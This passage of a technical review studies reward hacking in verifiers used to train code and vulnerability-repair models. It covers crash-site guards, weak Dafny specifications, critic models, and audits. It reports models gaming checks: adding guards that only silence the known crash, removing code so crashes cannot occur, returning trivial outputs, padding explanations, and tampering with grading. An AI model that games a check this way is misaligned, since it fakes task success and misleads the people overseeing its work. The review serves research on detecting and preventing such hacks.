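| Refuse lengths above 200 | No crash | 0 | 1 |
| Refuse lengths above 201 | No crash | 0 | 0 |

All five earn the reward, but only the last is correct. An attacker can defeat either of the first two by removing one character from the known record.

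Testing ten random lengths would expose a remaining crash 90% of the time if the patch refuses only length 230, and 69% of the time if it refuses lengths above 229. Crash testing would never reject the patch that refuses everything, since that patch never crashes. A single test with a valid record would reject it, but tests with valid records would accept both patches that still crash. About 95% of the time, ten random valid records would also miss the patch that wrongly refuses length 201.

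A patch can earn the reward by breaking the build or the test harness, because a program that doesn't run doesn't crash. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) therefore records each run as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive, and gives no credit for an inconclusive run. CyberGym's grader counts a timeout as "no crash", and a patch grader that did the same would reward a patch that made the program hang.

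### How often a stopped crash misleads

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) surveys 13 benchmarks and datasets used to evaluate patches. Three of them (SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix) judge a patch only by whether a single input still triggers a sanitizer report. PatchAgent and Vul4C also run the project's existing tests.

To measure how much such checks overstate success, Le and colleagues collected 112 old bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. They tested each patch against the known crashing input, the project's existing tests, and the tests that the developers had added with their own fix.

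| Model | Known input no longer crashes | Existing tests pass | Developers' new tests pass | Share of crash-stopping patches that fail the new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The existing tests rejected few patches from any model, so adding them to the verifier would hardly help. The developers' new tests rejected a third or more of the patches that stopped the crash. The share that were actually wrong is probably lower, because such tests can be too narrow and reject correct patches, as some of SWE-bench's do.

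Some of the rejections are clearly fair. The PHP function `range()` crashed when a caller passed it a number and an empty list. One possible patch throws an error unless both arguments are text. It stops the crash and passes PHP's old tests, but it breaks calls that combine a number with the text "0", which PHP is supposed to convert. The developers' new test makes such a call.

In *DeepDiff*, Sarker and Lahiri (2026) deliberately broke developers' correct fixes for memory errors by negating conditions, shifting limits by one and swapping arguments. Of the 496 patches this made wrong, 251 (51%) still stopped the known crash. Models make different mistakes, so 51% is not an estimate of the hacked share, but it shows that testing only the known crashing input can miss many wrong patches.

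*Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) examined 31 patches by GPT-4o that had stopped crashes in the Linux kernel. Its reviewers judged ten plausibly correct and 14 wrong. The other seven changed the right functions but didn't fix the cause. The reviewers judged the patches by how closely they resembled the developers' fixes, so some of the 14 may be valid repairs that work differently.

### Guards at the crash site

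Many of these patches add a check where the program crashed, although the mistake lies elsewhere. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler should pack a function call's arguments into an array when there are 15 or more. A wrong constant in one condition left 15 arguments unpacked, and the part of mruby that runs the compiled code then treated the first argument as the array and read invalid memory.

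The developers corrected the condition in the compiler. An agent instead added a check at the crash site to confirm that the first argument was an array. Other routines that read arguments have no such check, so a similar operation on arrays still reads out of bounds. If the first argument is an array, the check passes and the program silently uses that array's contents as the whole list of arguments.

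The sanitizer report encourages this kind of patch because its stack trace may leave out the faulty function. On SEC-bench's 300 repair tasks, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3%, and 81% of its patches changed a function in the stack trace. In the 92 tasks where the developers had made their fix outside those functions, 64% of the agent's patches still stopped the crash by changing a function in the trace. Some of these patches may be valid, since a bug can have more than one good fix.

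Shen and colleagues built PatchBench from 213 tasks where the correct fix lies outside the stack trace. They also moved old bugs into newer code and altered the surrounding lines, because about a quarter of agents' patches on SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' own. The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of tasks. Their pass rates fell to 75–82% when tested on more crashing inputs from a fuzzer, and to about 50% when the patch also had to preserve the program's behaviour. Across 11 agents, accepting patches on the original input alone inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83. The factor would probably be smaller on ordinary bugs, whose cause is often in the stack trace.

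The amount of context an agent receives also affects how it patches a crash. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), agents given unfiltered information about a crash tended to suppress the crash where it occurred. Human experts preferred patches from Kumushi, the paper's own system, to those from Codex by a 20% margin, a difference that automated checks did not detect.

Giving a model the crashing input can raise its score without improving its repairs much. Le and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.0 on the 62 Go tasks with and without the input, which in Go is a short program that calls the faulty function. With it, 16 more patches stopped the crash, but only four more passed the developers' new tests. In the 25 C/C++ tasks, the input is usually an unreadable binary file, and the reports already included a stack trace. With or without the input, 23 of the 25 patches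 stopped the crash, but only nine passed the developers' tests. Le and colleagues ran each setting once, so small differences may be chance.

### What stronger checks still miss

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem et al., 2026) checks patches with both the crashing input and developer-written tests. The benchmark has 920 vulnerabilities from 139 projects. Experts checked that each project's tests cover the vulnerable code, and agents cannot edit the tests. Recent models succeeded on 83% to 87% of tasks when given the crashing input.

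In a harder version, the agent must find a crash itself and then fix it. GPT-5.4 stopped the crash it had found in 66.2% of tasks and also passed the project's tests in 65.9%, so almost none of the patches that stopped the crash failed the tests. Those patches may have been good, but bad patches also passed. Shi and colleagues found that a small fraction of patches only added a guard at the crash site, and these count as successes.

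One of Sarker and Lahiri's damaged patches passes a CyberGym-E2E task while disabling the feature it was meant to repair. In OpenSC, a set of smart-card tools, a function turns a name into a position in an array without checking that the position exists. The developers' fix adds the missing check. The damaged patch adds it too, but reverses the test for whether the name was readable, so it refuses every readable name, including the one that caused the crash. It passes the crash check and the project's tests, just as a patch that refuses every record would pass in the constructed example if no test used a valid record.

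Fuzzing the patched program looks for other inputs that crash it. Meta (2025) did this for AutoPatchBench, a collection of 136 bugs that fuzzers had found in C and C++ projects. On a simpler subset of 113 bugs, several models produced patches that built and stopped the known crash in about 60% of cases. The patches also passed ten minutes of fuzzing and a comparison with the developers' fix in only 5% to 11% of cases.

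Fuzzing accounts for only part of that drop. Security experts reviewed 44 Llama 4 Maverick patches that had survived fuzzing and accepted five of them. Meta reports that models sometimes "cheated" by changing or removing code so that the crash could not occur. The models were from early 2025, and Meta's patch generator could rewrite only one function from the stack trace, which made guards at the crash site more likely.

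An agent can search for crashes more cleverly than a fuzzer. In Iranmanesh and colleagues' system, one agent writes an attack and another patches the program until the attack fails. The first agent then attacks the patched program. On 101 known vulnerabilities in C/C++ and Java, it found another working attack in 41 runs. No program checked whether these attacks differed in substance from the originals, so at most 41% of runs produced a new one. Each success still shows that the patch was incomplete.

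Every successful attack becomes a permanent test for later patches. The final patches blocked 84.7% of a separate set of attacks that the official fixes stop, compared with 78.1% for patches written in a single pass. The average cost rose from $0.45 to $2.09 per vulnerability. The attacker's chance of success did not fall from round to round, and four runs were still producing attacks when they reached the four-round limit.

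Comparing the patched program with the developers' fix can reveal broken behaviour that never causes a crash. Meta ran both programs on the fuzzer's inputs and compared their internal state after the patched function returned. Of the 44 patches that experts reviewed, the comparison rejected 32, all of them wrong, and accepted 12, including all five correct ones. Wrong patches made up 89% of those reviewed and 58% of those accepted.

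A difference from the reference patch may also be harmless. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified in which reviewers examined 77 patches whose behavior differed suspiciously from the reference. They judged 22 incorrect and four correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

The reference patch may be incomplete. In 2016, the developers of plexus-utils, a Java library, fixed a flaw that let an archive write files outside the folder meant for its contents. Their check tested only whether the file's path began with the folder's path, so a folder named `target_EVIL` passed as part of `target`. They closed the gap in 2025. Iranmanesh and colleagues found attacks that still worked after the official fix for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities they studied. A verifier that required a patch to behave the same as the reference would reject one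 that blocked these attacks.

Outside a benchmark, no reference patch exists yet, so Sarker and Lahiri compare the patched program with the vulnerable one on inputs that crash neither. In their tests, this caught 64% of the wrong patches that had stopped the known crash, but it also flagged 18% of the correct ones, because developers sometimes deliberately change how the program handles harmless inputs. The result depends heavily on the inputs, and the method caught only 10% of the wrong patches when the inputs came from simple changes to the file that triggers the crash.

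A language model can also judge patches without running them. In *PATCHEVAL* (2025), two such judges matched the result of running the known attack in 76% to 81% of cases. They sometimes rejected working patches written differently from the reference patch. This comparison used the known attack as the standard, so it doesn't show how well either judge detects a patch that stops only that attack.

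### Rewarding the silence

No published experiment appears to have trained a model by reinforcement learning with a stopped crash as the only reward, so nobody has measured whether this reward makes guards at the crash site more common. Meta has suggested that AutoPatchBench's tools could supply a training reward. Le and colleagues warn that each wrong patch accepted as a training example teaches a model to write more patches like it, but they did not test this.

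Published work on training models to repair vulnerabilities has mostly used rewards other than a stopped crash. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) attributes this to execution signals that are often weak or unavailable. In *Vul-R2*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked a second model whether a patch solved the problem as the developers' fix did, and added a bonus for similarity to that fix. *Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) also describes a reward that runs no code. A model can't earn these rewards just by stopping a crash, but it may lose reward for a correct patch that looks unlike the developers'.

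The experiments on other tasks suggest that crash-site guards would become more common during training. Agents already write them, and they work on any task that comes with a stack trace, much as listing the train names worked on every puzzle. When the true cause of a crash is hard to find, guards may be the only patches in a group that pass, and GRPO would then reinforce them strongly.

Rewarding guards at the crash site might do only limited damage, because a bounds check there is sometimes the right fix. Learning might then stall without collapsing, as it did with Egashira and colleagues' "Certainly" verifier.

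The reward would have little effect of any kind on a strong agent. If each attempt stops the crash 97% of the time, independently of the others, all eight attempts in a GRPO group pass in 78% of groups, and those groups give no training signal. A verifier that also used fuzzed inputs and checked the program's behaviour would separate good patches from bad ones more often, since PatchBench's best agents passed such checks on only about half of the tasks. It would still give no signal on tasks that no attempt solves, and all 11 agents failed the same 67 of PatchBench's 213 tasks.

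## Proof checkers, counterexample hunters and audits

Tests, crash checks and fuzzing all evaluate a program by running it on some of its inputs. Other options are to require a proof that covers every input, reward a second model for finding an input that breaks the program, or have someone audit a sample of the accepted programs.

### A proof is a finite witness

A machine-checked proof is a file of logical steps that a small program, the proof checker, can confirm one by one. The file is finite even when the claim covers infinitely many inputs. Let $\varphi(x,y)$ be the specification written as a formula, true when $y$ is an acceptable output for input $x$. A reward for proving a program $P$ correct then checks

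$$\exists \pi:\ \pi \text{ is a valid proof that } \forall x:\ \varphi(x,P(x)).$$

A proof checker's reward rests on an existential claim, that a proof of the program's correctness exists, and the submitted proof $\pi$ is the witness. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues point out in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that such a reward avoids the obstacle that Turing's theorem poses for testing, because the checker only has to confirm the proof it receives for one program. However, a correct program submitted without a proof earns nothing.

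If the specification of the record function from the constructed example is complete, no program with bug A or bug B can earn the reward, because no valid proof of its correctness exists. But if the specification requires only that the function never write outside its buffer, a function that refuses every record satisfies it, and this is easy to prove.

### Hacking the specification

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a model with this kind of reward. The tasks use Dafny, a programming language in which programmers state the conditions that a function's inputs and output must satisfy. An automatic solver then checks that the output conditions hold for every permitted input.

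The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on 618 programming problems that came with a Dafny specification. A program received a reward of 1 if the solver verified it and 0.1 if it only compiled. Programs that changed the specification or used a command that switches off the check received 0. On 265 held-out problems, the average reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 and then fell to 0.539. Because of the partial credit, an average of 0.581 means the solver verified between 53% and 58% of the programs.

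Tan then read the programs the model wrote for five held-out problems at each evaluation. The programs had become short and repetitive, and the model had found easy ways to earn reward. One specification required only that the result be zero or more, so the model returned 0. Another problem asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included a helper function that computed the answer, $ab-a-b+1$, so the model called that function.

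Returning 0 is a plain false positive because the program doesn't solve the problem. The farm program returns the right area on every input, but rewarding it fails in the same way as rewarding a copied patch, because the author wanted the model to work out the formula. Tan also saw the model drift towards programs that compiled but proved nothing. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, as it did in Zhang's experiments, a program that earns a reward of 0.1 while the other seven in its group earn nothing gets an advantage of $\sqrt7$, the same as a lone verified program. The thesis covers only five problems, too few to show how common any of these hacks were.

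To remove the bad specifications, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the source benchmark for difficulty, how faithfully the specification matched the problem, and how much of the answer the specification gave away. The filter kept 1,149 tasks. Only 196 of the 677 tasks from the original source survived, though some of the others may have been too easy. On the filtered tasks, the same model's held-out reward peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

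Faithful specifications made the reward rare. If each of eight attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the group contains both successes and failures with probability

$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8,$$

which is 57% when $p$ is 10% but only 8% when $p$ is 1%. All other groups teach the model nothing under GRPO. A larger model with 30 billion parameters, which could see the solver's error messages and try up to four times, went from verifying 5.4% of held-out tasks to 31.1%. The thesis sets that 31.1% beside the smaller model's 9.7%, but the two runs differ in too many ways to credit the error messages. In the logged attempts at held-out tasks, 87 of the 90 successes came on the first try.

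Tan reports no case in which the solver accepted an invalid proof. The errors were instead in the specification, which differed from what its author intended. A proof reward therefore resembles a crash oracle more than a test suite, because a proof checker accepts a wrong program only if the specification is too weak, the checker has a bug, or the model bypasses the checker.

Writing a strong enough specification can be difficult. Amrollahi and colleagues recall that the binary search in Java's standard library contained an arithmetic overflow for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough array. A proof that treated array indices as unbounded integers would also have missed it.

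### What proofs cost

Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often current models can supply the proof. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 tasks from Verina and VeriBench, two benchmarks for the proof language Lean 4. Each task is a single function with a finished specification. The model wrote a program, and the researchers ran ordinary unit tests on it. If the program passed, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, another 50 to prove that it was wrong for some input.

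| Outcome | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved correct | 15.3% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Proved wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 59.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% | 28.1% |
| Failed a test | 5.3% | 4.2% | 39.9% | 34.0% |
| Did not compile | 19.6% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 37.3% |

Of the programs that passed the tests, the models proved about a fifth to a quarter correct on Verina and about one in fifty on VeriBench. They never proved a program wrong, which may mean that most of the programs without proofs are correct, or that the models were bad at constructing counterexamples, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. If most of those programs are correct, a proof reward would have far more false negatives than false positives, the reverse of a weak test suite. The successors to both models would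 probably prove more.

The figures leave out the work of writing the specifications, because the benchmarks supplied them. Tan mentions that a team of expert mathematicians needed a month just to state one theorem in Lean. Repositories like those in SWE-bench have no formal specifications, so Amrollahi and colleagues had to write their own for the six SWE-bench bugs they studied.

### Paying for a counterexample

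A verifier can also reward a model for finding an input that refutes a universal claim. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains two language models against each other. The generator answers a task, and the critic names one requirement that it predicts the answer will fail, which for code can be a single test case. An external validator checks that requirement. If the answer fails, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0, and if it passes, the rewards are reversed. An invalid requirement earns the critic nothing.

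An answer $a$ to task $s$ is correct if it meets every requirement $c$, so its correctness equals the minimum of $R(s,a,c)$ over all $c$, where $R$ is 1 for a requirement met and 0 for one failed. Nobody can list every test case, so the critic takes over the search for the minimum:

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\ \min_{\text{critic}}\ \mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)].$$

The critic's reward rests on an existential claim, which a single failing case proves. The generator earns 1 when the critic finds no failing case, but this doesn't prove the universal claim that none exists, because the critic may have missed one. Saghir's objection to training attackers against defenders applies here too, since the generator learns to avoid only the failures that its critic can find.

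Wu and colleagues tested the method on short biographies, using a validator that looks up claims in Wikipedia. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, 88.9% of the claims were correct, against 86.7% for a method that checks every claim, and the validator did 76,800 checks instead of 438,949. Each biography had fewer mistakes on average (3.0 instead of 3.8), but also slightly fewer correct claims (24.3 instead of 25.1). In code generation, the method's average scores with two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B were 53.2 and 56.6. Wu and colleagues report that it beat earlier methods in both cases with only 9% of the training data.

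The validator needs the correct answer. If a critic submits a record of 137 characters to the record function and the function returns a string, this is a counterexample only if the specification requires a different string. A trusted reference program can check this, but neither the critic nor the generator may have access to it.

A mistake in the reference does more damage here than in a random test suite. Suppose the reference wrongly refuses records of exactly 201 characters. A random length exposes the disagreement once in 256 tries, so most correct programs would pass a short list of random tests. But a critic can learn to send 201 every time, so that every correct program fails and the generator earns reward only by copying the reference's mistake. Wu and colleagues do not report testing this, but their reward would not prevent it.

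Crashes avoid most of this problem, because a sanitizer can detect a memory error without a record of the correct output. The attacking agent in Iranmanesh and colleagues' repair system, for example, needed a working attack but no reference patch. A critic that counts only crashes as failures would still accept a patch that rejects every record.

### When the hacked share grows

Audits start from what the verifier has already accepted. Moya and colleagues explain why they are necessary, and their analysis begins with the conditions under which the hacked share grows. Call the correct responses $G$, the hacks $H$ and the rejected responses $N$, with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$. The acceptance rate is $p=p_G+p_H$ and the hacked share is $q=p_H/p$. For each group, let $\bar s$ be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction in which a small change to the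 model's parameters raises that logarithm fastest. If training follows the exact average reward, the hacked share grows when

$$(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G-\bar s_N)+q\,\lVert\bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2>0,$$

and only then. The part with $q$, called hack bias, is never negative. Hacks earn reward themselves and so pull the model towards more hacks, and the pull strengthens as they become more common. The other part, called leakage, is positive if learning to prefer correct responses to rejected ones also favours hacks over correct responses. It can also be negative, and then it may outweigh the bias.

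If correct responses and hacks push the parameters in the same direction, both parts are zero and the hacked share stays constant. This may have happened in Zhang's experiment on short Python exercises, where much the same tendencies produced both correct and wrong programs.

In the simplest case, the model chooses among one correct response, one hack and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. The logarithm of $p_H/p_G$ then changes at the rate $(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$, so the more likely of the two becomes even more likely relative to the other.

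The same formula applies to a crash reward if "hack" means an unwanted crash. Suppose the record function has both bugs, the author wants bug B, and the oracle rewards any crash. A model chooses among an overlong record, an empty record and an ordinary one, and initially picks each as often as random lengths would produce it. It starts with $p_H=54/256$ for the overlong record and $p_G=1/256$ for the empty one, so 98% of its crashes are already hacks, and that share rises with training. If the model instead had a separate score for each of the 256 lengths, all 55 crashing lengths would gain equally on average and the share would stay at 98%. An unwanted crash spreads at the expense of the wanted one when the model learns it as a single habit, such as "send a long record".

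A model can improve even as hacks make up a growing share of its accepted responses, if acceptance rises fast enough to compensate. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, correctness improved throughout training when hacks began as 10% of accepted responses, improved and then fell when they began as 30%, and fell from the start at 50%. Changing only the features of the rejected responses could also determine whether correctness fell, so the initial share of hacks alone doesn't predict the outcome.

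### What only an audit can tell

Moya and colleagues argue that the training log cannot reveal hacks, and they extend this argument to methods that try to remove them. If the true labels of the accepted responses were swapped, so that every correct response became a hack and every hack became correct, the verdicts, updates and log would stay the same. A rule that uses only the log to make hacks rarer under one labelling would therefore make correct responses rarer under the other. No such rule can guarantee fewer hacks without a loss of correct responses, even if its designer knows that hacks exist. Penalties that keep a model close to its starting point have the same limit, because they restrict how far the model moves but not the direction.

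The argument assumes that nothing in the log connects a response's content with its correctness. Crash logs often contain such a connection, because a sanitizer report includes the type of error and the function where it occurred. Someone who knows which bug the author wants can rule out many unwanted crashes from the report alone. A passed test suite produces no comparable record, so a reviewer has to read the program.

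Moya and colleagues tested an audit-based correction on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. Each task gave the model six digits and a table for replacing each digit with a pair, and a correct answer had to get all 12 resulting digits right. The verifier checked only the last two. Every prompt contained a hint in which those two digits were right and the rest were wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. The model first learned from a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers, then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 responses each.

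During training, an auditor revealed whether some of the accepted responses were correct. Let $\hat g$ be the estimated direction that raises acceptance and $\hat h$ the one that raises the probability of hacks. The correction moves the model against

$$v=\hat h-\frac{\hat g^\top\hat h}{\lVert\hat g\rVert^2}\,\hat g,$$

which is $\hat h$ without the part that lies along $\hat g$. Removing that part keeps the correction from slowing the growth in acceptance, so correct responses gain whatever probability the hacks lose. The table gives averages over five runs on new prompts.

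| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO without audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Correction, every accepted response audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Correction, a quarter of accepted responses audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Subtracting $\hat h$ itself, every accepted response audited | 99.7% | 98.4% |

Without audits, the share of hacked responses rose from 56% to 98% while the reward looked nearly perfect. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses took about 72 labels per run and removed most of the hacks. The more elaborate correction ended up no better than subtracting $\hat h$, but it improved faster. After five rounds, it got 85% correct on separate prompts, compared with 66% for subtraction.

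The experiment made both the hack and the audit unusually easy. The model had practised copying the hint, the hint worked on every prompt, and the auditor's labels were exact because the answers were known. If half of all attempts passed in a run the size of Xiaomi's, auditing a quarter of the accepted responses would take about 3,000 audits per step. Only another model could do that many, and its mistakes would enter the training. Rajan's two model reviewers, for instance, often disagreed about which patches were wrong.

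The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, which is false for many repository tests and for the strict twin-build rule on SEC-bench Pro. An audit of accepted responses misses any correct work that the verifier rejects. Moya and colleagues note that when a verifier rejects some correct work, overall correctness can fall even as hacks become rarer. This happens if the model's rejected correct responses decline faster than its accepted correct responses increase.

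An audit can also examine the verifier before any training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, did this for tasks where a model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by citing the features that mattered. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can compute the true reasons for every decision. One imperfect verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so citing extra features never lowered the score.

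In an audit with prepared explanations of known quality, this verifier preferred the worse of two explanations 21% of the time. It also tended to score explanations too high. A 4-billion-parameter model then learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three mattered. Its score from the verifier reached 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average over two runs.

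The audit predicted which kind of failure each imperfect verifier would cause, but how much damage they caused varied between setups. Arunkumar and colleagues also describe code verifiers as exact, which is hard to reconcile with the audits of SWE-bench.

### Whether a fixed reward can last

*The Verification Horizon* claims that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. This is an observation from the Qwen Team's experience, not a proven result. A fixed reward can fail because the model learns to hack it, or because it saturates, which happens when nearly every attempt passes and the reward no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. The team concludes that the verifier has to improve along with the model.

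The team's training data give some support for the worry about hacking. After the team removed obvious leaks from the training environments, attempts that tampered with the grading system passed only 41% of the time, compared with 60% of all attempts. Attempts that retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time. Such retrieval occurred in only 4% of attempts and correlated weakly with passing, but it still helped attempts pass, while the leaks that the team could seal in advance no longer did. Rajan's results also support this worry, since a stronger attacker could hack more than twice the share of SWE-bench tasks with the tests unchanged.

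Simulations by Moya and colleagues show that a model can also keep improving under a fixed, imperfect verifier. But the simulations fix the list of possible responses in advance, so they cannot represent a model that becomes able to produce new hacks. RLAC's trained critic comes closer to what the Qwen Team recommends, and Wu and colleagues report that it worked better than a fixed critic.

*The Verification Horizon* also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide every interesting property of every program. This is a weak argument against proof rewards because, as Amrollahi and colleagues explain, a proof checker only checks a certificate for one program. If the specification is right, even a stronger model cannot get a wrong program accepted unless it can attack the checker.

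A crash oracle that rewards any memory error is similar, since a real memory error stays real however skilled the model that finds it. Both rewards can still saturate. For example, a crash reward for the bugs in ExploitBench would saturate with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.
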